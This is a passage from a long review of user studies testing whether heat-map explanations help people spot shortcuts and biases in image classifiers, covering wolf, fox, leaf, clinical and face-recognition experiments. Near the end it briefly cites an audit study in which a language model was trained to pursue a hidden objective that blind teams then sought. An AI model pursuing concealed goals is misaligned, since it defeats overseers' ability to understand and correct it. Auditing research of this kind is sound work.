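In the leaf task, the model sorted leaves into two plant families, Betulaceae and Celastraceae. The researchers chose families that people can't tell apart by shape, so participants had to notice finer features such as veins and edges. Gradient maps, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients helped participants significantly.

Plain gradient maps were among the least useful methods for the wolves but among the most useful for the leaves. Grad-CAM, which ranked first for the wolves, gave no significant benefit for the leaves. Colin and colleagues suggest that a method's usefulness depends on the size of the relevant features. Snow covers a large area, which suits Grad-CAM's broad patches, while a gradient map breaks it up into speckles. Grad-CAM's patches are too coarse to pick out a vein on a leaf.

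This explanation is plausible, but it's hard to apply when searching for an unknown shortcut, because no one knows in advance whether the shortcut will be large or small. SmoothGrad was the only method that helped significantly in both tasks, so it may be the safest choice of the six.

The fox task used ResNet50, a standard network trained on ImageNet. The researchers chose red foxes and kit foxes because the network often confused the two, so they could show equal numbers of right and wrong answers. None of the methods helped. People without maps got only 58.8% right in the last round, so they had learned little about the network from the examples.

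Earlier research had also found maps unhelpful on ImageNet. Shen and Huang (2020), in *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, showed online workers photographs that a network had mislabelled and asked them to guess, from five options, which wrong label it had given. In the stricter of two experiments, workers without maps guessed correctly 73% of the time, and those with maps 63%.

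The maps also lowered accuracy, from 59% to 41%, on 18 pictures where the network had apparently relied on the scene, for example by answering "shower curtain" for a bathroom with no curtain. The contrast with the husky result may come from the task. Here the workers had to guess each answer from a single picture, with no series of examples from which to learn a rule. They also saw five maps at once, some of which blacked out much of the picture, and "shower curtain" may be easier to guess when the whole bathroom is visible.

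### Where a model looks and what it uses there

To find out why the maps helped with the wolves but not the foxes, Colin and colleagues first checked whether the fox maps were less faithful to the model. They deleted each map's top-ranked pixels, and the fox maps did no worse on this test than the others. Across the other two tasks, some of the most faithful methods were among the least useful to people.

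The researchers also measured the maps' complexity by how much an image-compression program could shrink them. Simpler maps were more useful with the wolves, but complexity didn't explain the failure with the foxes either.

They favour the explanation that a heat map shows which part of an image affects a model's answer, but not which feature of that part matters. If a map highlights the snow behind a wolf, most people can guess what matters about it. If it highlights a fox's ear, the network might be using the ear's shape, size or fur colour. Both kinds of fox have ears, so knowing the location doesn't help people much in predicting the answer.

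To test this, they cut out the areas that each method highlighted and measured how similar these areas looked in the two classes. The measure is based on a neural network and roughly matches human judgements. Higher numbers mean the areas look more alike.

| Method | Husky and wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.241 | 0.312 | 0.380 |
| Occlusion | 0.282 | 0.277 | 0.410 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.285 | 0.286 | 0.384 |
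| Integrated gradients | 0.292 | 0.411 | 0.388 |
| Gradient | 0.304 | 0.334 | 0.378 |
| Gradient times input | 0.309 | 0.440 | 0.378 |

The fox scores are mostly higher than the others, as the explanation predicts. Colin and colleagues suggest that maps may stop being useful once similarity passes a threshold, but a simple threshold doesn't fit the data, because integrated gradients scored 0.411 on the leaves, slightly above every fox score, and still helped people significantly.

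In the husky and wolf task, the less alike a method's highlighted areas were, the more useful the method was. This held from Grad-CAM down to the two weakest methods, which were equally useful. However, the pattern has another possible explanation. A map that correctly picks out the background will highlight snow in some pictures and grass in others, which look very different. A map that scatters its highlights over the whole picture will produce areas that look more alike. The similarity score may therefore partly measure how well a map showed where the shortcut was, rather than what it was.

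The comparison between tasks is also limited because there were only three tasks, and they differed in many other ways. The husky model used a simple shortcut that people could learn, but ResNet50 may have confused the foxes for several reasons, in which case no short explanation would have helped much.

A test that also shows what the model uses should be better. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method for this. The team included all four researchers from the earlier study. CRAFT cuts pictures into small crops and runs them through part of the network. It then looks for a few patterns that can be combined to reproduce the network's internal response to each crop. For each pattern, or concept, it shows example crops and a heat map of where the concept appears.

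ResNet50 labelled a picture of an astronaut on the moon as "shovel". An ordinary heat map showed only which areas of the picture affected the label. CRAFT's examples suggested that the network had treated the lunar soil as "dirt" and the spacesuit as "ski pants", which people often wear when shovelling snow.

Fel and colleagues tested CRAFT on the same three tasks. Its utility was 1.53 for the wolves, 1.15 for the leaves and 0.87 for the foxes. It did best on the wolves, where Grad-CAM had already worked well, and barely better than SmoothGrad on the leaves. If missing information about what the network used had caused the failure with the foxes, CRAFT should have helped most there. The results don't directly support that explanation, but they don't refute it either, because the examples may not have captured the relevant details of the foxes.

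Fel and colleagues recruited new participants for CRAFT but compared them with the earlier study's control group, which had received no explanations, so differences between the two groups could have affected the scores.

### A second repeat

Geng and colleagues ran all their conditions together, with 161 new participants in the husky and wolf task. They compared CRAFT, an older concept method called ACE and their own method, VisionLogic, with the same two kinds of control group. They didn't test Grad-CAM as an explanation on its own. Participants studied 5, 10 and 15 photographs in the three rounds instead of 5 in each round.

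| What people saw | Accuracy in the last round | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 70.3% | 1.00 |
| Unrelated map | 70.0% | 0.92 |
| ACE | 74.6% | 1.01 |
| CRAFT | 65.3% | 0.89 |
| VisionLogic | 91.0% | 1.25 |

VisionLogic was significantly better than every other condition. It finds a few internal features that are enough to reproduce the model's answer, then uses Grad-CAM to suggest which area of the picture activates each feature. It then blurs that area, and shows the user the area only if blurring it switches the feature off. This is a kind of edit test, although it checks the effect on the feature and not on the model's final answer.

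The result supports the original finding that marking the right area can help people predict a biased classifier's output. It comes from a different research group, although that group was testing its own method. VisionLogic marked areas with boxes on the photographs, so participants mainly learned where to look, which seems to be enough when the shortcut is as familiar as snow.

CRAFT's large benefit disappeared, which shows how much these scores can change between studies. The presentation may be partly responsible, because Geng and colleagues showed CRAFT's explanations as boxes too, to make the comparison fair. If people didn't also see the example crops, they would have missed what CRAFT was developed to show, which is what information the model used.

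In this study too, none of the groups given explanations did better on the foxes than the group given none. But the group without explanations already predicted about 86% of the answers correctly, compared with 60% in the original study, so the maps had much less room to help.

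## Clinicians and lay people judging biased models

In a randomised study published in 2023, 457 hospital clinicians diagnosed patients with help from AI models, some of them deliberately biased. The biased models lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without heat maps and by 9.1 points with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Lay people did no better in a later test with face-recognition models. In another study, people with machine-learning experience got between a quarter and a third of the questions wrong even with a map designed to reveal the right answer.

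### Three biased models

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) report the clinicians' study in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They tested whether clinicians can review the logic of medical AI, as regulators hope. The US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make that logic as transparent as possible for this purpose, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

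The participants were doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each read up to nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs can no longer supply the blood with enough oxygen or clear enough carbon dioxide from it. The descriptions included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, the clinicians judged separately whether pneumonia, heart failure or COPD (chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lasting narrowing of the airways) was a cause. Accuracy was the share of these judgements that were correct.

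Participants saw the first two patients without AI, to establish each group's baseline. The next six patients came with a model's scores from 0 to 100 for the three diagnoses. For three of them, all the scores came from a standard model, and for the other three, one score came from a biased model. The last patient came with advice from a hypothetical colleague instead, according to The Hospitalist.

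Each clinician met only one of three biases, chosen at random. The trial's registration, which the website Syfrah reproduces, lists them:

| Diagnosis | The biased model always gave a high score when |
|---|---|
| Heart failure | the patient's body mass index was 30 or more |
| Pneumonia | the patient was 80 or older |
| COPD | the X-ray had gone through an image filter |

The scores for the other two diagnoses stayed standard, and the clinicians did not know which kind of model they were seeing. Clinicians were also randomly assigned to receive heat maps (226) or no heat maps (231). Those in the heat map group saw a Grad-CAM map whenever a score was above 50.

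For the pneumonia bias, the researchers trained a model to predict age and presented it to clinicians as a model for pneumonia. On the X-ray of a patient who did not have pneumonia, the heat map marked the collarbones, the other chest bones and the spine, where low bone density is a sign of age. A standard model's map for a patient who did have pneumonia marked the lung. The bone map accurately showed what the biased model relied on, so a clinician who thought about it had good reason to ignore the score, but some still diagnosed pneumonia.

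The other two biases were probably harder to see. Body fat has a location on an X-ray, but a bright area over soft tissue may not look suspicious. A filter changes the whole image, as inversion did to the X-rays at Mount Sinai, leaving no particular area for a heat map to highlight. The study's main results combine all three biases, so they don't show whether the bone maps helped more than the others.

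### How accuracy changed

Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time (95% confidence interval 68.3% to 77.8%). The table gives the change from that figure in percentage points.

| Model | Heat maps | Change in accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard | Yes | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased | No | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased | Yes | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

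With a biased model, clinicians who saw maps did 2.3 points better than those who did not, with an interval from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. Jabbour and colleagues conclude that the maps did not mitigate the harm, but the interval leaves this uncertain. The maps could have made things slightly worse or undone nearly two-thirds of the harm. The interval does exclude the result regulators would want, in which clinicians with maps do as well as they would have alone.

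With the standard model, the maps added about 1.5 points, nearly the same gain as with the biased model. If clinicians had been using the maps to catch the bias, the gain should have been much larger with the biased model.

Averaging over three diagnoses also understates the biased models' effect, because only one of the three scores was biased. If the clinicians' accuracy on the other two diagnoses did not change, an 11.3-point drop in the average means that their accuracy on the biased one fell by about 34 points.

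Jabbour told the university that the clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. The study can't show which step failed, because it measured only the clinicians' diagnoses. A clinician who never noticed the bright bones and one who found them odd but trusted the score would give the same wrong diagnosis. The biases were also plausible: old age makes pneumonia more likely and obesity makes heart failure more likely, so a high score for such a patient would not have seemed absurd. The clinicians also had little chance to see a pattern in three biased scores mixed with sound ones, whereas DeGrave and colleagues had needed many X-rays to see theirs.

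Doctors may gain little from heat maps even when the model is sound. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans unaided, then with a model's prediction, then with the prediction and a SmoothGrad map. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction, and to 88.5% with the map added. The gain from adding the map was not statistically significant, and since the maps came last, practice could account for it.

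### Questions about the picture and questions about the model

Müller's 2024 review groups 68 studies by what people had to decide. In 27 of them the question was about the picture, such as whether a scan showed a tumour. In 37 it was about the AI, such as what it would answer or whether it was biased, and four studies asked both. Among studies that included a group that saw no explanations, just over half found some benefit from explanations. Benefits were less common when the question was about the picture.

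The clinicians' study belongs there and isn't among the 68 studies, so it adds to the evidence. Müller found no convincing benefit from heat maps on easy pictures, where people can see the answer for themselves, and little benefit on harder ones. Laypeople estimating the age of a face or telling similar birds apart showed a gain only when researchers compared their results with random guessing. Experts reading medical scans or sonar images usually gained nothing. The clear exception was teaching, where people who saw maps as feedback while learning to tell similar categories apart did better afterwards, when they worked without help.

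Maps can also do harm in these tasks by making people agree with the model. In several of the studies, people agreed with the model more often but were no more accurate, and in some they copied its mistakes. In work by Sayres and colleagues (2019), which Müller cites, medical experts with maps found disease in normal images.

Other kinds of explanation carry the same risk. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) reports an online experiment on explanations that compare a case with similar ones. The researchers varied the amount of persuasive but uninformative material, which they call trust junk, in the explanations and found that it increased support for a model that discriminated by race or gender.

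Results were more favourable when the question was about the AI, and most favourable for finding bugs and biases. Müller calls the evidence on that task the most consistent in the review and concludes that heat maps are a valuable tool for it. This is the most favourable verdict on heat maps from anyone who has surveyed the user studies, and it deserves weight because people who debug classifiers want maps to help them find biases.

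The eight publications Müller cites agree, but their support is weaker than it first appears, and they are far from eight independent results. Two, by Balayn and colleagues (2022) and Sun and colleagues (2023), report interviews with AI developers, who said that maps help them form and test ideas about what a model uses. Two more, the wolf experiment of 2016 and the first dog-breed study, had no separate group without maps. Another two, by Colin and colleagues and Fel and colleagues, compared their participants with the same control group. Müller also set no minimum standard of quality, and only 52.9% of the 68 studies reported a statistical analysis of how people performed.

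The interviews also showed that developers who found an apparent problem in a few maps tended to stop looking for other problems, a danger that experiments with a single planted fault would not reveal.

Müller also found that maps helped with questions about the AI mostly when the model was wrong, but helped with questions about the picture only when the model was right, since a map of a wrong answer directs attention to the wrong place. The second pattern would explain why the bone maps did so little for the clinicians. It would also mean a larger gain with the standard model than with the biased one. The clinicians' results show no sign of that, though the intervals are too wide to rule it out.

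### A shortcut at the border, and a biased face recogniser

In one of the eight publications, *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022; published in Nature Machine Intelligence in 2023), Achtibat and colleagues asked people directly whether a model relied on a shortcut at the border of the image. They compared ordinary heat maps with maps of single concepts.

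Their method, concept relevance propagation, modifies LRP, which passes the whole score back through the network to the pixels. The new method stops at a chosen layer, keeps the relevance of one filter (a unit that responds to one kind of pattern) and sets the rest to zero before continuing. Suppose a score of 10 is split at that layer among three filters, with 6 points for one that responds to manes, 3 for lettering and 1 for fences. An ordinary map blends all three, while the map for the lettering filter distributes only its 3 points, which land on the lettering. Beside this map, the user sees other pictures in which the same filter mattered, which help show what it responds to.

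The method can also work backwards from a filter to the classes that use it. In one search, the researchers began with a map that highlighted a horizontal band across the middle of a picture, where there was a watermark. They found that several classes depended on the filters that detected it. Achtibat and colleagues warn that deleting such a filter altogether could damage any classes that use it for a good reason, and suggest correcting one class at a time.

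According to Müller, the maps in the user test helped people recognise when a model relied on the border, but were less helpful for recognising when it did not.

Newer kinds of explanation often beat ordinary heat maps. Müller's review found 25 studies that compared ordinary maps with an extension of them or with something else, and the ordinary maps lost in 76% of them. But about half of the publications in the review ran their user study to evaluate their own new technique, so the researchers had a reason to want it to win. Such results may not hold up. Another team, for example, could not repeat CRAFT's success on huskies and wolves.

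The result was worse for faces. In *Do explanations expose bias?*, Rodrigues, Ehinger and colleagues (2025) had 40 people each make 32 comparisons of LRP maps from face-recognition models. A fair model was trained on a balanced set of computer-generated faces. In the training data for one biased model, all the dark-skinned faces looked straight at the camera, and in the data for the other, all the light-skinned faces did.

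People chose the fair model over the model with the dark-skinned bias 52.8% of the time, which is close to guessing (*p* = 0.36). They chose the model with the light-skinned bias over the fair model 58.1% of the time (*p* = 0.005). Their confidence was not reliably related to which model was fair.

The second result suggests that the maps misled people, but it is less certain than its p-value suggests. Judging by the percentages and p-values, each figure is based on about 300 answers. The binomial test treats these answers as independent, but they came from only 40 people, and someone who disliked the look of one model's maps would probably have disliked them each time. The first result doesn't depend on the answers being independent, because a clear signal in the maps would have produced a figure well above 52.8%.

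The fault was also hard to show in a heat map, because it came from training the models without side views of some faces. A heat map shows which parts of a face counted towards an answer, and a model trained without profiles may still rely on the eyes and nose, so there is no giveaway to highlight, such as a tag in the corner of the image. The experiment is therefore more informative about bias in the everyday sense, where a model serves one group worse than another, than about shortcuts.

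### A map that gives away the answer

A poor result with real maps could mean that the maps were bad or that people couldn't use them. In *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) tried to separate the two explanations by adding an "oracle", an artificial map that follows simple rules and has nearly the same pattern for every question with the same answer. Someone who worked out the rules could get the answer from the map alone.

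The participants had experience with machine learning and did one of two tasks. In the first, they compared two models meant to detect buses and trains. One had trained on correct labels. The other had trained on pictures of cars, vans and trucks labelled as buses and trains, so it was really a car detector. After studying 32 examples with both models' answers, participants said which model was more likely to be right about each of 12 new pictures, and which they would deploy in three situations. In the second task, they judged whether blurring part of a picture would change a model's answer.

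Some people saw maps only for the examples. Others saw them for the test questions too.

| What people saw | Choosing between models | Effect of blurring |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 67.8% | 56.9% |
| SmoothGrad, examples only | 80.0% | 65.3% |
| SmoothGrad throughout | 48.9% | 63.3% |
| Grad-CAM, examples only | 68.6% | 63.1% |
| Grad-CAM throughout | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| Oracle, examples only | 72.2% | 54.2% |
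| Oracle throughout | 75.6% | 68.1% |

After Im and colleagues corrected for making six comparisons, no group differed significantly from the one without explanations. But the study was tiny. The percentages are consistent with groups of five to seven people, usually six, and with groups that small, a difference in the first task had to reach about 19 points to be significant. SmoothGrad's 12-point gain, when people saw it only with the examples, could be real or could be due to one or two unusually careful participants. Im and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was too small to detect minor improvements, but it was also too small to detect fairly large ones.

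The oracle's score is still informative without a comparison, because people who understood the oracle should have got nearly everything right. They got 75.6% and 68.1%, and their descriptions of what the maps meant varied widely. This shows that a map can contain information in a very simple form without the person looking at it understanding it. It does not quite show that people would fail with a perfectly faithful map, since they had to work out the oracle's code from examples, while a bright patch on a copyright tag needs no decoding.

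Participants' written descriptions of the models were more revealing than their scores. In the first task, the key observation was that one model responded to cars. Only 16.7% of people without explanations mentioned this, compared with 12.5% of those with SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM and 41.7% of those with the oracle, an artificial explanation. By these figures, only the oracle helped people describe the models more accurately, though Im and colleagues conclude that explanations helped in general.

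In the blurring task, real maps seem to have distracted people from a simple pattern: if the model had detected no bus or train in the original picture, blurring did not change its answer. Of the people without maps, 83.3% mentioned this, compared with 12.5% of those with real maps. If the groups had 6 and 24 members, as the percentages suggest, that is 5 of 6 people against 3 of 24, and Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.002. People with Grad-CAM maps instead offered more elaborate theories, about the angle of the vehicle or streaks of similar colour. Alqaraawi and colleagues had worried about the same kind of distraction.

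### How correct a map has to be

More accurate maps might help people who struggle with today's. Developers of attribution methods usually assume they would, and judge a method by how correctly it reflects the model. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption by controlling how correct the maps were.

The researchers avoided photographs because people can often guess what a model does with a dog or a bus. Instead, they showed 200 participants wiggly curves of 200 points. Each curve contained an added peak (class A) or valley (class B) 30 points wide. Random ups and downs of similar size made it hard to find, and a heat map marked where to look. The "AI" was simulated and always answered according to the added peak or valley, so the researchers knew what a correct map should mark.

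They then slid the highlighted region sideways, so that 85% of it still covered the peak or valley in one condition and only 55% in another. Each participant saw only one kind of map, practised on 20 curves with feedback, and then predicted the AI's answer for 20 more without feedback. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Correctness of the maps | Predictions correct | People who named the right pattern |
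|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

People shown maps that were 70% or 55% correct did significantly worse than those shown perfect maps, and hardly better than chance. Going from 70% to 55% made no meaningful difference, perhaps because accuracy was already close to chance at 70%. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive. Accuracy was 6.6 points lower at 85%, with an interval from 14.8 points lower to 1.7 points higher. Baer and colleagues suggest a threshold somewhere between 70% and 100%. Improving a method's correctness score from 55% to 70% may therefore not help users, at least in a task like this one.

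In the condition shown in the top row of the table, the maps were perfect apart from some deliberate speckle, and the rule was only "peak or valley". Even so, only 23 of the 51 participants got at least 16 of the 20 predictions right, while many of the others stayed near chance. The map showed them where to look, but they had to work out for themselves what mattered there. Colin and colleagues had suggested this difficulty as the reason maps failed on the foxes, and here it appears without the complications of a real network. Across all the conditions, 23 participants described only the highlighted areas when the researchers asked what pattern the AI used, and said nothing about the curve underneath.

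Some people also predicted well without naming the right rule. Of the 23 people who did well with perfect maps, only 12 named the right pattern; nine named a wrong one and two named none. An abstract shape is hard to put into words, so some of the nine may have understood more than they wrote. Still, this is a reason to be careful in interpreting the repeated husky and wolf tests, which scored only predictions.

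People were also poor judges of their own understanding. With 55% maps, 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although the group's predictions were close to chance. With perfect maps, 59% agreed. The ratings correlated with actual performance only when the maps were fully correct, and then mainly among people who predicted well.

Baer and colleagues had no group without maps, so they can't say whether the poor maps misled people or merely failed to help. Their simulated AI was also always right, so a correct map showed both what the model used and what mattered for the task. With a Clever Hans classifier these differ, so a correct map of the age model marks the bones and looks wrong to anyone who knows that pneumonia is in the lungs. Baer and colleagues propose independently varying whether the map matches the model and whether it matches the task, to find out whether people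 notice flawed reasoning when a map shows it accurately.

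## Why the showcases and the blinded tests gave different answers

People had different tasks in the showcases and the user tests. In a showcase, researchers can choose their pictures, edit them to check a hunch and leave fruitless searches out of the paper. In a user test, outsiders spend a few minutes on a fixed set of pictures and then give an answer to be scored. Heat maps helped most when the shortcut was obvious and people had to predict the model's answer, and less when people had to decide whether to recommend the model. It is still unclear how much each difference matters, because researchers have rarely changed one while holding the others fixed.

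The table lists the main cases by date. A shortcut is separate if it isn't part of the object that the model should recognise.

| Case | Who chose the shortcut | Who knew it | Visible and separate | Choice of pictures | Control group | Sound model | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse tag, 2015 | Nobody | Nobody | Yes | One horse picture, then random horse pictures | No | Yes, a second classifier | Answers after edits | Researchers found it by eye |
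| Wolf and snow, 2016 | Researchers | Researchers | Yes | Ten, two of which broke the pattern | No | No | Naming the snow; trust | 12 of 27 named it before the maps, 25 after |
| Captions, 2017 | Researchers | Researchers; the questions named it | Yes | Four per question | No | Yes | Rating picture against caption | 52% right (guessing: 50%) |
| Pneumonia, 2018 | Nobody | Researchers suspected the hospital | Metal token yes, other traces no | Test pictures from two hospitals | No | Yes, from balanced data | AUC as the training data changed | Confirmed without maps |
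| Aeroplane padding, 2019 | Nobody | Nobody | Yes | All aeroplane maps, sorted by a program | No | No | Scores after new padding | Researchers missed it by eye, then found it by sorting |
| Skin ink, 2019 | Nobody | Researchers suspected it | Yes | 130 lesions with and without ink | No | No | False positives | Confirmed by paired photographs |
| COVID-19, 2020 | Nobody | Researchers suspected a shortcut | Markers yes, body position no | Researchers' choice from thousands | No | No | Output after edits | Maps gave leads, edits confirmed some |
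| Dog backgrounds, 2020 | Researchers | Researchers | Yes | All contained the shortcut | No | Yes | Readiness to sell | Two of three kinds of map lowered the faulty model's rating |
| Wolf and snow again, 2021 | Researchers | Researchers | Yes | Half of the model's answers wrong | Yes | No | Predicting answers | 84% right with the best maps, 63% without |
| Dog breeds, 2022 | Researchers | Researchers; some users had a hint | Tag and stripes yes, blur no | Not reported | Yes | Yes | Recommending the model | Without a hint, median 3 with maps and 4 without |
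| Clinicians, 2023 | Researchers | Researchers | Bones yes, image filter no | Fixed set of patients | Yes | Yes | Diagnoses | No clear benefit |

The researchers read the maps themselves in every case where the shortcut arose by accident, and outsiders read them only when the researchers had planted the shortcut. The table therefore can't separate the effect of an accidental shortcut from the effect of who read the maps. Only three of the eleven cases had a control group, all since 2021.

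### Which pictures people see

A heat map can highlight a tag only in a picture that has one, so the choice of pictures may determine the result. Everingham and Winn (2007), in *The PASCAL Visual Object Classes Challenge 2007 (VOC2007) Development Kit*, count 287 horse pictures among the 5,011 for training and validation. *Two-phase weakly supervised object detection with pseudo ground truth mining* (2021) lists 274 among the 4,952 for testing. In total, 561 of the 9,963 pictures, or 5.6%, show horses. If a fifth of the horse pictures have a tag and no others do, about 1.1% of the whole collection has one.

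For a random sample of *n* pictures, the chance of getting at least one tag is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

where *p* is the share of pictures with a tag.

| Random sample | At least one tag | At least two tags |
|---|---|---|
| 10 horse pictures | 89% | 62% |
| 10 pictures from the whole collection | 11% | 0.5% |
| 50 pictures from the whole collection | 43% | 11% |

The last column matters because a person can easily dismiss one bright corner, but two with the same lettering look like a pattern. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one tag, a person would need to look at 14 horse pictures or 265 pictures from the whole collection.

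The person would also need to open the right map. The classifier gives each picture 20 scores, and each score has its own map. People appear in 40% of the training and validation pictures, and many horse pictures include a rider. Someone who opened only the "person" map for a tagged picture might see no sign that the tag mattered.

Bach and colleagues had both advantages. They examined one category at a time and averaged the heat maps over a random sample of 47 to 177 pictures for each category and model. Even a sample of 47 horse pictures would contain about nine tags.

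The most direct evidence that the choice of examples matters comes from a test with text classifiers. Ribeiro and colleagues showed each participant only six messages, picked either at random or by SP-LIME, their program for choosing varied explanations. Participants then decided which of two religion classifiers would do better in the real world. More of them chose correctly when SP-LIME had picked the messages.

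In another experiment, online workers improved the worse classifier by crossing out words that seemed irrelevant to religion. Each worker saw ten messages, and the next worker in the chain saw explanations from the retrained classifier. Chains of three people removed an average of 200 words when SP-LIME selected the messages and 157 when the messages were random. SP-LIME's selections also led to better classifiers.

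Ribeiro and colleagues isolated the effect further in a simulation. They added ten meaningless features to the data and programmed a simulated user to distrust any that appeared in an explanation. This user recognised every bad feature it was shown, so only the choice of examples could affect the result. When the user saw just a few examples, SP-LIME's selections did much better than random ones.

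No study in the table made this comparison with pictures. This explanation also can't account for every disappointing result. In the caption test and the first dog-breed study, participants could see the possible shortcut throughout, but with some kinds of heat map they could still only guess whether the classifier used it.

### Which cases get published

Suppose 100 teams each read the heat maps of one classifier, and 20 of the classifiers rely on a shortcut. Five teams find their classifier's shortcut from the maps. Another 30 teams each investigate a suspicious bright patch and find, after an edit test, that it is harmless. Only the five teams that found a shortcut publish.

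In a hypothetical example, heat maps succeed in 5 of 20 cases, and only 5 of the 35 leads they produce are good. If only the successes are published, someone who reads the papers will see heat maps succeed five times out of five. Nobody knows the real numbers, because researchers don't keep a public record of the heat maps they read without result.

The aeroplane padding is a rare published miss, and Lapuschkin and colleagues could report it only because they found the padding later. A shortcut that nobody finds can't be counted, so even a record of every success and known miss would overstate how well the maps expose shortcuts.

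User studies are also open to selection, even when teams aren't testing their own methods. A team that sets out to question heat maps has a more striking paper if the heat maps fail. But a user study reports a score for everyone who took part and passed the screening, so readers can see the failures within it.

### What one confirmed case proves

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, object to arguing from examples at all. They think researchers too often assume, without checking, that a method reflects what the model does and that the example shown is typical. Reading maps by eye makes it easy to cherry-pick, even unintentionally. People can also see what they expect to see in a map, as they do with the inkblots in a Rorschach test.

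Their remedy is to state a claim that could be false, choose a baseline, and then test the claim. If a method is supposed to help people, the test should include people. When they wrote, they could cite only a few such tests. In one, from 2017, heat maps did not help people predict how a program would answer questions about pictures.

Leavitt and Morcos show how to strengthen a vague claim about neurons in several steps. The same can be done for heat maps:

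| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Heat maps give people insight into classifiers | Too vague to test |
| A heat map has led someone to an unsuspected shortcut | Bach and colleagues found the horse tag |
| People with maps are better at working out what a biased model uses than people without them | Colin and colleagues found this for snow, judging by predictions |
| Maps make people doubt faulty models but not sound ones | Adebayo and colleagues found weak signs of this |

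Leavitt and Morcos consider merely showing that something exists to be weak evidence. The horse case can be defended because a claim about what is possible needs only one example. Leavitt and Morcos partly support this defence, since they say such a result is worth more when there was strong evidence against it beforehand. People had used the horse pictures for years without reporting the tag. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a similar failure with the religion messages, where people looked at many of a classifier's mistakes without noticing the serious problems in the data.

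The horse case therefore proves that a heat map can lead people to a shortcut they did not suspect. It doesn't show how often this happens, and it is only moderate evidence that the team needed the map to find it.

The claim about the horse classifier itself is stronger. According to *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026), which takes up Leavitt and Morcos's argument, a debugging claim that can be proved wrong needs a stable cause, predictable effects from interventions, and clear criteria for success. The claim that the classifier relies on the tag meets these conditions well. Anyone can paste the tag onto a picture of a car, predict that the classifier will answer "horse", and check the result.

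Other examples in the same literature have less support. Lapuschkin and colleagues also studied programs that play video games. In a pinball game, the maps stopped marking the flippers, and recordings of the games confirmed that the program scored by nudging the table instead. In six training runs on Breakout, the relevance assigned to tunnels through the wall rose as training went on, and they concluded that the program was learning to build tunnels.

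Lapuschkin and colleagues did not move the tunnel in Breakout to see whether the relevance followed it. Atrey, Clary and Jensen later made that kind of change for a Breakout program, and the bright region did not move with it. Their maps were of a different kind, so this result doesn't refute the earlier interpretation. But a reader just persuaded by the horse tag example might easily trust the tunnel interpretation as much.

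### Knowing what to look for

Adebayo and colleagues favour the explanation that researchers already know or suspect the shortcut. It fits most of the cases in the table, but not the horse tag or the padding.

Their own user study is the only one in the table that varied this knowledge at random. It gives the explanation little support, because the hint did not change the faulty model's median rating among people who saw SmoothGrad maps.

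These results may differ because knowing what to look for helps mainly when people can act on it. A researcher who suspects a hospital tag can look for pictures with tags, open the heat map for the relevant class and then erase the tag. Participants who were given a hint could only rate what the researchers showed them.

Auditors of language models have begun to work blind while choosing their own methods. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, then asked four teams who did not know the objective to investigate the model using any methods they chose. Three of the teams found the objective.

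Knowing the answer also affects people who read about a showcase. Bach and colleagues mark the copyright tag with a red ellipse in their figure. This is good practice in a paper, but a reader who has seen the ellipse can no longer judge whether the map alone would have been enough to reveal the tag. The tag seems obvious afterwards, so the reader is likely to expect too much of the next map.

An experiment could measure this hindsight by asking one group to name the shortcut from unmarked maps, then telling a second group the answer and asking them to estimate how many of the first group had succeeded. None of the studies in the table did this. The repeated wolf test is a rough comparison. People in it got about one prediction in six wrong, even with the best maps and a shortcut as obvious as snow.

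### Snow, tags and blurs

A shortcut can be hard to find because the heat map can't mark it clearly, as with a blurred background, or because the viewer can't tell what the mark means, as with the texture of a fox's ear. Snow is easy to mark and easy to recognize, so it works well in a showcase and is an easy case in a test.

A printed tag is easy to mark and name, but a heat map may highlight its edges even when the model ignores it. Leavitt and Morcos describe experiments from 2018 in which researchers reset a model's internal numbers and several methods still produced nearly the same maps. Many of the maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines the shapes in a picture without using the model at all. People's eyes are drawn to edges too, so such a map can look sensible whatever the model does.

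Letters are mostly edges, which may be why tags and captions stood out on the heat maps even when the model did not mainly rely on them. Snow has fewer sharp edges, so when a map highlights snow, that may be better evidence that the model relied on it.

Most of the evidence that the kind of shortcut matters comes from comparing heat maps rather than from testing people. The main results of the 2022 study and the clinicians' study don't break down people's answers by kind of shortcut.

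### What people have to answer

People who understand a model equally well can get very different scores depending on whether they predict its answers or rate it. SmoothGrad is a useful example because Colin and colleagues and Adebayo and colleagues both showed its heat maps to participants.

In the last round of the repeated wolf test, people with SmoothGrad maps predicted 78.0% of the answers correctly, against 62.9% for people without maps. Suppose that everyone with a map either worked out the rule and got every answer right, or did no better than the group without maps. Then about 41% of them had worked it out, because

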